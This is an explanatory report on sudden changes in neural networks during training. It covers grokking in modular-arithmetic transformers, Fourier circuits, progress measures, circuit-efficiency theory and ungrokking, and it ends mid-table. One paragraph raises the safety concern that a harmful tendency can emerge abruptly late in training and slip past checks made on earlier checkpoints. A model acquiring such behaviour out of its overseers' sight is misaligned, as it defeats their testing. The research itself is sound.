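# Phase transitions in model mechanisms during fine-tuning, and what studies of grokking in toy models tell us about them

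## What do "grokking", "mechanism" and "phase transition" mean?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network on a smaller or more specific dataset. Developers use it to turn general language models into assistants or specialised tools. Several research groups report that a model's internal workings can change suddenly during fine-tuning, and they often call this change a "phase transition", a term from physics. Researchers understand sudden learning best in a much simpler setting, where a small network learns arithmetic from a table of examples. Such a network can memorise its examples, make no visible progress for a long time, and only then start to answer new questions correctly. This late generalisation is called grokking.

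### How a network trains

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: a token with logit z gets the probability exp(z) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The loss measures how wrong the model is. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01 and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69.

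Training lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved. Each step moves every weight in the direction that reduces the loss, and the learning rate sets how far. Most training uses a small random batch of examples at each step, which makes the steps noisy; this is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Many set-ups add weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, so a weight stays large only if the gradient updates keep counteracting the shrinkage.

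Because each training step is small, the weights change almost continuously. Sudden jumps normally occur in quantities computed from the weights. For example, if the correct answer's logit rises slowly and overtakes the highest logit among the wrong answers, the model's top choice flips in a single step, even though both logits barely changed in that step.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in training, and researchers compare checkpoints to see how the model changed. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Running the same experiment with several seeds shows whether a jump results from the set-up or from the random choices in one run.

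### Mechanisms and circuits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it through two kinds of component, attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a "query" computed at one token with "keys" computed at others, turns the matches into weights with a softmax, and uses those weights to mix the "values" from those positions. An MLP transforms the information at each position separately. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can delete or replace one head's contribution and see how the output changes.

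A mechanism is a set of network components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this kind of research, describes a circuit as a mechanism drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges. Here the two words mean the same thing. The standard example is the induction circuit. Given the sequence A B C A B, one attention head records which token came before each token, and a later head uses that record to find what followed B last time and predict C.

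Barez and colleagues caution that a circuit analysis can capture a real causal pathway and still miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. So when a mechanism seems to appear suddenly, part of it may already have been there unnoticed for some time.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. The model learns to predict the next token across a large and varied body of text. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same kind of loss but trains on pairs of prompts and desired responses. In fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of copying reference ones. A grader scores them, which can be a program that checks the answer or a second network trained on human preferences, and the gradient steps make high-scoring responses more likely. A change in the model's behaviour therefore also changes the data it trains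 on next.

Full fine-tuning can alter every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, that many experiments on fine-tuning now use. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small addition to it, so that the layer computes with

W + (α/r)BA

in place of W. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number chosen in advance, and α is a constant that scales the addition. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is therefore zero at first, and the fine-tuned model begins exactly where the pretrained one stopped.

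With rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. For an input x, the layer's output changes by αb(a·x). The update measures how far x points along a and adds a proportional amount of the fixed direction b to the output. A square matrix with 12,288 rows holds about 151 million numbers, while its rank-1 update holds 24,576. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights and matrices of that size. However, they adapted only attention weights, and rank-1 updates to many matrices still involve many directions in total. A low-rank update can also have a large effect, because b can be long and later layers can amplify what it adds.

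### Grokking as first reported

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables such as division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 wraps round to 0 after 96, as the hours on a clock wrap round after 12. The division table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, because nothing can be divided by zero. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn that 5 comes after 4 only from the entries. The transformer had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting token embeddings.

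In the best-known run, the network was trained on half of the table's entries and tested on the other half. Its training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the held-out half until about step 100,000, and its accuracy there came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The held-out loss rose between roughly step 100 and step 100,000 before falling again. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network had only memorised the training entries.

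The rise looks sudden in the published plot, but the horizontal axis is logarithmic. By the figures just given, the rise took several hundred thousand steps, longer than the plateau before it. Grokking is defined as late generalisation, whether or not the rise is fast and whether or not anything inside the network changes quickly.

The delay also depends on the set-up. Power and colleagues left weight decay out of that run to show how late generalisation can begin. In other experiments, they found that weight decay more than halved the data the network needed. For a table of permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries in the training set, removing one further percentage point of data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%, while the time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With plenty of data, the two curves rose more or less together and there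 was no grokking. On one of the more complicated formulas, the network never generalised within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. In an interactive essay, the research group Google PAIR calls grokking "a contingent phenomenon" that disappears when model size, weight decay or the amount of data isn't right.

### Phase transitions in physics

As water heats up at normal pressure, its density falls slightly until it reaches 100 °C, where it turns to steam and its density drops about 1,600-fold. Temperature is the control parameter here, the setting that someone varies from outside. Density is the order parameter, the quantity that distinguishes liquid from steam.

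Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, sorts transitions into two kinds, and a magnet shows both. In a first-order transition, the order parameter (for a magnet, its magnetisation) jumps. When the external magnetic field on a cold magnet falls through zero to negative values, the magnetisation jumps from a positive value to a negative one. In a continuous transition, the order parameter's behaviour changes at a definite point, but without a jump. As a magnet warms with no external field, its magnetisation shrinks smoothly to zero at a critical temperature and stays at zero above it.

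First-order transitions often show hysteresis, meaning that a system's state depends on its history as well as its current settings. When the field around a magnet reverses, the magnet keeps its old direction until the opposing field is strong enough to flip it. The same happens when the field reverses again, so the magnet can point either way at the same field. Clean water can similarly stay liquid below its freezing point. Physicists call such a state metastable, which means it lasts until a disturbance carries the system over the barrier to the more stable state.

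Strictly speaking, no finite system has a phase transition. Kadanoff gives the argument for a simple model of a magnet. Its equilibrium properties all follow from the sum Z = Σ exp(−H/T) over every possible configuration, where H is the energy of the configuration and T is the temperature in energy units. With finitely many configurations, Z is a finite sum of smooth, positive terms, so Z is smooth, and so is its logarithm, from which the other properties follow. A true break (a singularity) needs infinitely many terms. In practice, the curve gets steeper as the system grows. A litre of water holds more than 10²⁵ molecules, so the rounding at its boiling point is far too narrow to see.

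Neural networks are also finite, and the ones in grokking experiments are small. Calling a change in a network a phase transition, in the physicist's sense, is therefore a claim about what happens as something gets larger. Bi, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) that a steep curve at a single size cannot support this claim, so they compared several sizes. For addition modulo a prime p, they treated p as the size of the system and the fraction of the table used for training as the control parameter. Their order parameter measured how strongly the network's internal activity concentrates in a few leading directions. The change occurred at a training fraction of about 0.4 and grew sharper with larger primes, but they could not determine whether the transition is first-order or continuous.

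Most machine learning papers use the term "phase transition" far more loosely. In this report, the weaker term "sharp change" means any rapid change in a measured quantity, whatever the cause. "Discrete transition" makes the stronger claim that the model passes between two distinct states rather than along a continuum. Evidence for a sharp change is easy to find, but it is not by itself evidence for a discrete transition.

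### Sharp over time, or sharp across settings

Papers use "phase transition" for two kinds of result. In the first, a behaviour appears partway through a single fine-tuning run, for example between steps 400 and 450. In the second, researchers fine-tune, say, twenty copies of a model, each with a slightly different learning rate or data mixture, and the finished models fall into two groups with a boundary between them. Only the second has a control parameter in the usual sense of a setting held fixed while the system settles, because the step count keeps changing as the network trains.

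Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, distinguish two kinds of phase transition. They studied a tiny network that compresses several features, six in one example, into two numbers and then reconstructs them. During SGD training, the loss stays on a plateau, then drops suddenly to another plateau as the columns of the weight matrix move into a new geometric figure. Chen and colleagues call these drops dynamical transitions. A Bayesian phase transition occurs in the probability distribution over all possible weights given n data points, when most of the probability moves from one region of weights to another at some critical n. It involves no training run. Bayesian transitions have an exact mathematical definition, whereas the formal status of dynamical ones "has remained elusive". Chen and colleagues conjecture that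 a Bayesian transition underlies each dynamical one. Their experiments support this link in the toy model but don't show that it holds in general.

Supercooled water illustrates the difference. It freezes at a particular moment, while its temperature is constant and already below the freezing point. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that grokking is similar, with the network sitting in a low-accuracy metastable state until the noise of SGD pushes it over a barrier. If that is right, the time of the jump depends partly on chance, while the existence of the two states depends on settings such as the strength of regularisation (of which weight decay is one form).

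### A change in behaviour, or a change in mechanism

A model's behaviour is the outputs it produces for given inputs, and its mechanism is how it computes them. Either can change sharply without a sharp change in the other.

A model's behaviour can change suddenly while its internals change gradually. Google PAIR trained a small network that had to learn to ignore distracting digits in its input. The test loss dropped suddenly when weight decay removed the last connections to those digits, but most of the weights moved smoothly from the memorising solution to the general one. In the modular-arithmetic networks, a general mechanism likewise grows during the plateau. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually took on an induction-like role. The heads' combined contributions produced a sharp change, although no single head changed sharply.

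Networks can also differ in mechanism while performing equally well. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59 and varied how much of the attention mechanism was active, from none (a fixed, uniform pattern) to all of it. Among networks that had all reached 100% accuracy on held-out data, they found two procedures. Both place the numbers on a circle, but the "Clock" adds angles by multiplication, whereas the "Pizza" averages the two points and works from their midpoint. Networks with little attention mostly used the Pizza and those with more used the Clock, and the boundary between them moved as the networks got wider. Zhong and colleagues describe the switch as sharp, but they also allow for hybrids that use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others, which would make the change steep but not discrete.

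This example is disputed. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, analysed whole groups of neurons across hundreds of circuits and concluded that both architectures implement the same algorithm, through equivalent representations. If so, Zhong and colleagues' measurements distinguish two variants of one algorithm. The general possibility has other support, however. Barez and colleagues point to evidence that the components that carry out an algorithm can be replaced by others during training while the algorithm persists. Under the definition used here, that is a change of mechanism, and testing the model's answers could miss it.

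Abrupt changes are a practical problem for safety because developers test checkpoints and then keep training. Barez and colleagues argue that if a capability or a harmful tendency can appear within a short stretch of training, behavioural tests of an intermediate checkpoint give only limited assurance about the final model. An explanation of a model's internals can become outdated in the same way. Internal measurements might give earlier warning where a mechanism forms before the behaviour it supports, but in nearly all demonstrations so far, researchers already knew what the finished mechanism looked like and searched back through saved checkpoints to find it.

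## What changes inside a small network when it groks modular addition?

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) gives the most complete demonstration of a mechanism forming before the behaviour it supports. Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the algorithm that a small transformer had learned for modular addition by the end of training, then checked earlier checkpoints to see when it had appeared. The algorithm had been developing for thousands of steps while the network still failed on pairs outside its training set.

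The task was addition modulo 113. The network took two numbers and an equals sign as input and output a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. The training set contained 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and the test set contained the rest. The network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 ReLU neurons. Training used strong weight decay, and each step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch. The network soon fitted the training pairs perfectly, but its test accuracy came close to 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

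### The algorithm the network learned

We can place the 113 numbers evenly round a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The numbers are in their usual order when k = 1, but when k = 14 the order changes because each number sits 14 places further round than the one before it. The cosine and sine of the angle give a number's position on the circle.

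The trained network used five of these circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Writing w for 2πk/113, the computation on each circle has three steps:

1. The embedding, which is the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the position of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
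3. The output weights compare that position with the position of every candidate answer c, by computing cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This equals cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 when c is the right answer and smaller otherwise.

The network adds up the results from the five circles, so the logit for c is roughly proportional to the sum of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113) over the five values of k.

For example, if a = 50 and b = 80, their sum is 130, which is 17 modulo 113. On the circle with k = 14, 50 is at 70.1° and 80 is at 328.1°, so their coordinates are (0.34, 0.94) and (0.85, −0.53). The identities in step 2 combine these into (0.79, 0.62), which is the point at 38.2°, where 17 is. The network doesn't have to subtract 113, because angles that differ by a full turn mark the same point on the circle.

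Step 2 is the hard step because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. An attention head can do this because it multiplies its attention weights by the values it copies. In two of the four heads, both factors varied as waves of the same frequency, so their product contained terms such as cos(wa)cos(wb). The other two heads mostly amplified the embeddings.

### Why one circle is not enough

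On the ordinary circle, with k = 1, the right answer 17 scores 1 and its neighbour 18 scores cos(2π/113), which is about 0.998. The softmax depends on differences between logits, so the network would have to multiply these scores by about 6,500 to give 17 a lead of 10 over 18. Weight decay discourages weights that large.

Choosing another frequency moves the problem elsewhere. With k = 14, the scores of 17 and 18 are well apart, at 1 and 0.712. But eight jumps of 14 places make 112 places, one short of a full turn, so 25 now sits right beside 17 and scores 0.998. Adding a second circle helps because its neighbours are different: with k = 35, 25 sits almost opposite 17 and scores −0.990. With equal weight on each of the five frequencies, the scores for 50 + 80 are:

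| Candidate answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 33 and 1, which tie, and the correct answer, 17, still leads them by 2.41. Multiplying the scores by a little over four is now enough to give 17 a lead of 10.

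### How well the evidence supports this account

Nanda and colleagues tested their account mainly with the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each frequency. A modulus of 113 gives 56 distinct frequencies. The embedding had sizeable components at only six of them, and later parts of the network made significant use of five.

They then replaced the network's logits with the cosine formula, fitting one weight for each frequency. The formula explained 95% of the variance in the logits, and the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Since the formula did better than the network, the part of the logits it leaves out was mostly noise. In the opposite test, they removed the ten directions that carry the five frequencies (one cosine and one sine for each) from the MLP's output. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving all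 113 answers the same probability (4.73).

Four more runs with different seeds learned the same algorithm, but each used a different set of three or four frequencies, which could not be predicted from the other runs.

### Restricted loss, excluded loss and the three phases

A progress measure is a number computed from a model's internals that tracks a mechanism as it forms. Nanda and colleagues defined two such measures based on the algorithm the trained network had learned.

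Restricted loss is the loss the network would have if it used only the circuit. To compute it for a checkpoint, the researchers ran all 12,769 pairs through the network and took the Fourier transform of the logits over both inputs. They set every component to zero except the constant term and those that make up cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at the five key frequencies, then computed the loss from the remaining logits.

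Excluded loss does the reverse, measuring the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies from the logits. A memorised table of answers should be spread over many frequencies, so deleting the five key ones should barely damage it. If excluded loss rises, the network has come to depend on the circuit even for pairs it had already memorised.

These measures divide the main run into three phases:

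| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

Circuit formation is the important phase. Over 8,000 epochs, the network went from relying on memorised answers to relying on the Fourier algorithm, while the training and test losses both stayed flat. Test accuracy stayed low because the memorising components were still there, and on unseen pairs their errors outweighed the circuit's answer. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, accuracy improved even before training had removed those components. The test loss dropped only during cleanup, when weight decay removed them.

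The jump in behaviour came late, after the mechanism behind it had grown gradually. Some changes inside the network were less smooth. The curve of restricted loss bends where grokking begins. During cleanup, which still took 4,600 epochs, the sum of the squared weights fell sharply, and the weights became concentrated in a few frequencies much faster than before.

The network did not grok without weight decay or another suitable form of regularisation. In a run with no weight decay, excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit never formed. When the training set contained at least 60% of the pairs, the network generalised straight away and still learned the Fourier algorithm, so this circuit can form without a long plateau.

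Loss can drop abruptly even without memorisation. Nanda and colleagues also trained a transformer on five-digit addition with fresh examples at every step, so it had nothing to memorise. The loss fell in several separate drops as the model learned different digits of the answer, with no gap between training and test loss. When they limited the model to 700 examples, the gap appeared and the model grokked. A theory of grokking therefore has to explain both why loss drops abruptly and why test loss falls later than training loss.

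### The clock and the pizza

Zhong and colleagues call the algorithm above the Clock. They also describe a second algorithm, the Pizza, which differs in step 2. The midpoint of a and b lies on the line at half the sum of their angles, and a Pizza network doubles that angle to get the angle for a+b. It can do this without multiplying its inputs because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and neurons that output zero for negative inputs can easily compute absolute values.

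The Pizza method cannot determine the sum from a circle on which the two inputs are opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. In general, the Pizza's score for an answer is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which shrinks towards zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. Extra circles compensate, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one Pizza network to a single circle, it was right on 32.8% of pairs, compared with 91.4% when they left it three.

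The extra factor distinguishes the two algorithms. In that network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits on each isolated circle, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. Many of the paper's networks used neither algorithm in a clean form. By its strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

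Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute that the Clock occurs in practice. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and also analysed two models published by Zhong and colleagues, one labelled Clock and one Pizza. In both published models, the inputs to the first-layer neurons at a given frequency formed the same flat disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. Both models also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, a pattern thought to be distinctive of the Pizza. This is good evidence that the Clock and the Pizza are more alike than they had seemed. It is weaker evidence about how grokking unfolds, because the team trained its own networks on 90% of the pairs with very little weight decay, conditions that shouldn't produce a long plateau.

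*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both kinds of network as carrying out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the frequencies together leave only one. The worked example fits this description, since k = 14 cannot distinguish 17 from 25, which is about 113/14 places away, but the other frequencies can.

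All these accounts include the circles and the sum over frequencies, but they differ on the step in between, which matters for the progress measures. Restricted loss keeps only waves in a+b, whereas a Pizza network's logits also depend on a−b, so applying this measure to a Pizza network would discard part of the working circuit.

### Other networks that grok

The order of events in Nanda and colleagues' main run isn't universal. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) studied a network with a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons that groks a task called sparse parity. The input was a string of 40 values, each +1 or −1, and the correct output was the product of three of them. The network had to learn which three from 1,000 examples.

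Merrill and colleagues identified the part of the network that determined its predictions at a given moment by deleting neurons, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, for as long as the predictions stayed the same. Before the jump, the predictions depended on a large share of the neurons. At the jump, the number needed fell by orders of magnitude, and the final subnetworks in five runs had only 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. The neurons in the final subnetworks had about the same average weight size as the others until slightly before the jump, when their weights began to grow rapidly and the other neurons' weights decayed.

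Merrill and colleagues describe this as a competition between a dense subnetwork that generalises poorly and a sparse one that takes over. The new mechanism was much less visible before the jump than it was in modular addition. Some of this difference may come from the choice of measure, because weight size and pruning are generic measures, whereas Nanda and colleagues measured the specific frequencies of a known algorithm. Merrill and colleagues also point to earlier work on parity that found measurable progress before the jump.

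They also found that "memorisation" is a loose name for the first phase, because a transformer learned that a + b equals b + a before it grokked addition. Before grokking, it was already right on about as many test pairs as it could solve by swapping the two numbers and looking up the memorised answer.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, saw the same early use of symmetry in a network without attention, trained on 75% of the pairs modulo 23. They describe the later phases differently. The test loss dropped sharply while the weights were still growing overall, as the strongest frequency in each neuron kept growing and weight decay pruned the weaker ones. From about step 10,000, weight decay slowly raised test accuracy to 100% over a long second stage. In the run that Nanda and colleagues studied, by contrast, the weights were already shrinking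 during circuit formation. All of these networks went from fitting the training data to a cleaner general solution, but the point at which test performance jumps depends on the set-up.

Different parts of a network can also change at different times. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that in studies of modular addition, the output layer typically takes on a circular structure before the embedding does. When a circuit "forms" therefore depends on which layer the researcher examines.

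### Predicting the circuit before training

Taking a finished network apart shows which circuit it has but, as *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out, doesn't explain why training arrives at waves. He et al. offer part of an answer. In a simplified version of their network that starts with small random weights, every neuron contains every frequency, and the frequencies compete as they grow. In each neuron, the winner is the frequency that starts out largest and whose waves in the input and output weights are best aligned. Random initialisation thus selects the frequencies, which would explain why they differ between seeds.

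More ambitiously, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, used the task itself to calculate where a network's embeddings should end up before they trained it. Their method applies to tasks in which a network completes the multiplication table of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each combination. Addition modulo 113 is one example. Their main example was the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, which are combined by doing one rearrangement after the other. The table's symmetries determine a small number of subspaces (sets of directions) that can support an exact solution. For the rearrangements, the smallest suitable subspaces have 16 of the embedding's 120 dimensions, and there are two of them.

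Twenty networks trained in the ordinary way memorised their training pairs by step 390, and the median network grokked at step 64,050. When Jeong and colleagues confined the embeddings to the calculated subspace from the start, the median fell to step 150. Starting the embeddings closer to a random subspace of the same size had no effect. They also confined networks to subspaces in which some elements are indistinguishable, and calculated the highest accuracy this would allow. Across 163 combinations of group, task and subspace, the trained networks' accuracy levelled off within 3% of the predicted maximum on average.

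The undisturbed runs fit the pattern seen in modular addition. The share of the embedding inside the right subspace started at 0.133, the level expected by chance, and began to rise long before test accuracy did. The median share was 0.545 at the moment of grokking and 0.905 by the end. During the plateau, at step 10,000, almost all of the group structure in the networks' logits concerned whether a rearrangement was odd or even, a distinction that alone cannot raise accuracy above 1/60.

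Jeong and colleagues then tested whether the alignment was a cause. They paused runs at step 5,000 and rotated the embeddings towards the right subspace, which shortened the delay by a factor of 2.2. The same rotation at step 30,000 shortened it by a factor of only 1.4. Because changing the alignment changed the timing, this is stronger evidence than a progress measure that only moves before the jump. But the relationship is loose in individual runs. Eight of the twenty networks finished with only 33–58% of the embedding in the subspace and still generalised fully.

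For modular addition, the theory gives the cosine and sine of a single frequency as the smallest solution, but it doesn't determine which frequency. When the modulus is prime, every frequency distinguishes all the numbers. With a modulus of 113 there are 56 equally good candidates, so the theory could not have predicted that the network would use frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The theory also needs a task whose symmetries are known and visible in the input. When Jeong and colleagues put an ordinary encoder in front of the network, the calculated subspace was no more useful than a random one.

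### What made the case easy

Several features of the modular addition setup made this analysis possible, and language models have few of them. The task has an exact mathematical description, so Nanda and colleagues could interpret the waves once they had found them. It has only 12,769 possible inputs, so they could run every one through every checkpoint and take an exact Fourier transform. A language model has too many possible inputs for this. The network also had a single layer and, as far as the tests show, a single circuit for a single task. Even so, the analysis took a great deal of manual effort.

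Nanda and colleagues also derived these measures from the finished network, which gave them the list of key frequencies that restricted loss requires. Barez and colleagues describe this as the usual procedure for progress measures and consider grokking its most complete demonstration so far. Nanda and colleagues mention that one could do without the list by computing excluded loss separately for all 56 frequencies and taking the highest value. This would work during training, but only for someone who already knows that the solution will consist of frequencies.

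Using restricted loss and excluded loss, Nanda and colleagues could see a circuit forming thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped, but they had no threshold for predicting when the jump would come.

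## Why does learning sometimes jump?

Knowing which circuit a network builds doesn't explain why it memorises first, why the general circuit takes so long to form, or why test accuracy then rises so quickly. Some of the main theories explain why training moves from one solution to another, and others explain why the move comes after a long plateau. The theories also differ on whether the two solutions are separate states, which they must be for the transition to be discrete.

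### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) starts from two opposing pressures on a network that already fits its training data. Larger weights give larger logits, which make the network more confident and lower the loss a little further, while weight decay shrinks the weights. The paper calls a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. An efficient circuit gains more from growing and loses less to weight decay, so it should end up stronger.

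On this account, grokking happens only when a network can learn both a memorising circuit and a general one, and the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. The network therefore memorises first. Training can then lower the total penalty by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one.

Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed tables of answers: a general table that was right on every input, and another that was right on the training inputs but confidently wrong on the rest. Gradient descent could change only the strength of each table. With all three conditions in place, the test loss fell long after the training loss. When the general table was the less efficient one, the test loss never fell, and when both tables could be learned equally fast, there was no delay.

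In this simulation, whether the network blends the two circuits or switches between them depends on κ, which represents the network's depth. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. Making a circuit w times stronger therefore multiplies its weight-decay penalty by w^(2/κ). With κ = 1, doubling a circuit's strength quadruples its penalty, so the solution with the lowest total penalty is a mixture. With κ = 4, doubling the strength raises the penalty only 1.4-fold, and the solution with the lowest total penalty uses only one circuit. If the memorising circuit's penalty gradually rises, the best solution changes smoothly when κ = 1, but when κ = 4 it jumps from using only the memorising circuit to using only the general one. A barrier separates these two solutions, because a small amount of a new circuit adds more penalty than it removes.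 This jump is the counterpart of a first-order transition in physics.

In this theory, memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because a memorising circuit must store another answer for every added example, whereas a general circuit already gives the right answer. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Below it, memorising is more efficient and the network should not grok. Changing the strength of weight decay should not move this threshold, because the same penalty applies to both circuits.

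Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 to measure separately how large the weights must be for memorisation and for the general circuit. To get pure memorisation, they gave the training pairs random answers. For the general circuit, they used large training sets and checked that the Fourier algorithm's waves accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. As the dataset grew, memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same logit, but general ones did not. Results varied considerably between seeds, perhaps because some choices of frequencies are more efficient than others.

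### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If a network that has already grokked trains further on a dataset below the critical size, memorising becomes more efficient than generalising, so the network should lose its ability to generalise. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. Their experiment is a form of fine-tuning, although they don't describe it that way.

To test for ungrokking, researchers trained networks on all 12,769 input pairs and then continued training on a small subset. The networks already answered every pair in the subset correctly, and none of those pairs contradicted the general rule. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the remaining pairs still fell to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. As predicted, the final accuracy hardly depended on the strength of weight decay. The researchers found similar results on many of the other arithmetic and permutation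 tasks they tried. Ungrokking is a special case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old ability as it trains on something else, but here the researchers only removed examples.

Final test accuracy drops sharply over a narrow range of subset sizes, but the networks' internal measurements change gradually. Varma and colleagues split each network's logit for the correct answer into a part from the Fourier algorithm and a remainder, which they attributed to memorisation. The ratio between the parts changed smoothly with dataset size, spanning six orders of magnitude, and networks trained on some intermediate subsets ended with middling accuracy. The split is imperfect and tends to overstate the general circuit. It still suggests a gradual shift in the balance between the two circuits, which appears as a sharp drop in accuracy because accuracy depends only on which logit is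 highest.

Near the critical dataset size, a network that starts from random weights might generalise late and only partly, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six clearly ended this way. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. One network with 1,532 training pairs stayed near 55% for about ten million epochs, then rose to 100% as the overall size of its weights suddenly dropped. They speculate that training had found a second, more efficient general circuit, which would mean that even modular addition has more than two solutions.

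The two experiments also give different thresholds. A semi-grokking run reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 training pairs, whereas networks that had already grokked kept the same accuracy with only 800–1,000. This looks like hysteresis, since the outcome depends on where training started. The networks that started from a grokked solution also reached a lower training loss than those that started from random weights. However, Varma and colleagues expect many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalised fully with more training, so part of the difference may come from stopping too early. They concede that a single critical size is "an oversimplified concept".

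The theory has two larger gaps. It relies on weight decay, but networks can grok without it, although usually more slowly. Varma and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that gradient descent has a weaker regularising effect of its own. The theory also assumes that there are no circuits between the memorising and the general ones. Varma and colleagues expect language models to contain many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds, in which case a shift from one to the next could be gradual.

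### How smooth equations produce a plateau

The circuit efficiency explanation assumes that the general circuit is slow to learn. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed how a single equation can produce both a long wait and a steep rise. They studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step between them. Under simplifying assumptions, learning splits into independent patterns. Each pattern has a strength s in the data, and the network represents it by the product of two weights, one from each layer.

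The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so when both are close to zero, neither moves much. If the two weights start out equal, their product a follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The solution, for a starting value a₀, is

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

With s = τ = 1, the times are:

| Starting value a₀ | Reaches 10% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% | Time from 10% to 90% |
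|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 | 2.2 |
| 0.000001 | 5.81 | 6.91 | 8.01 | 2.2 |

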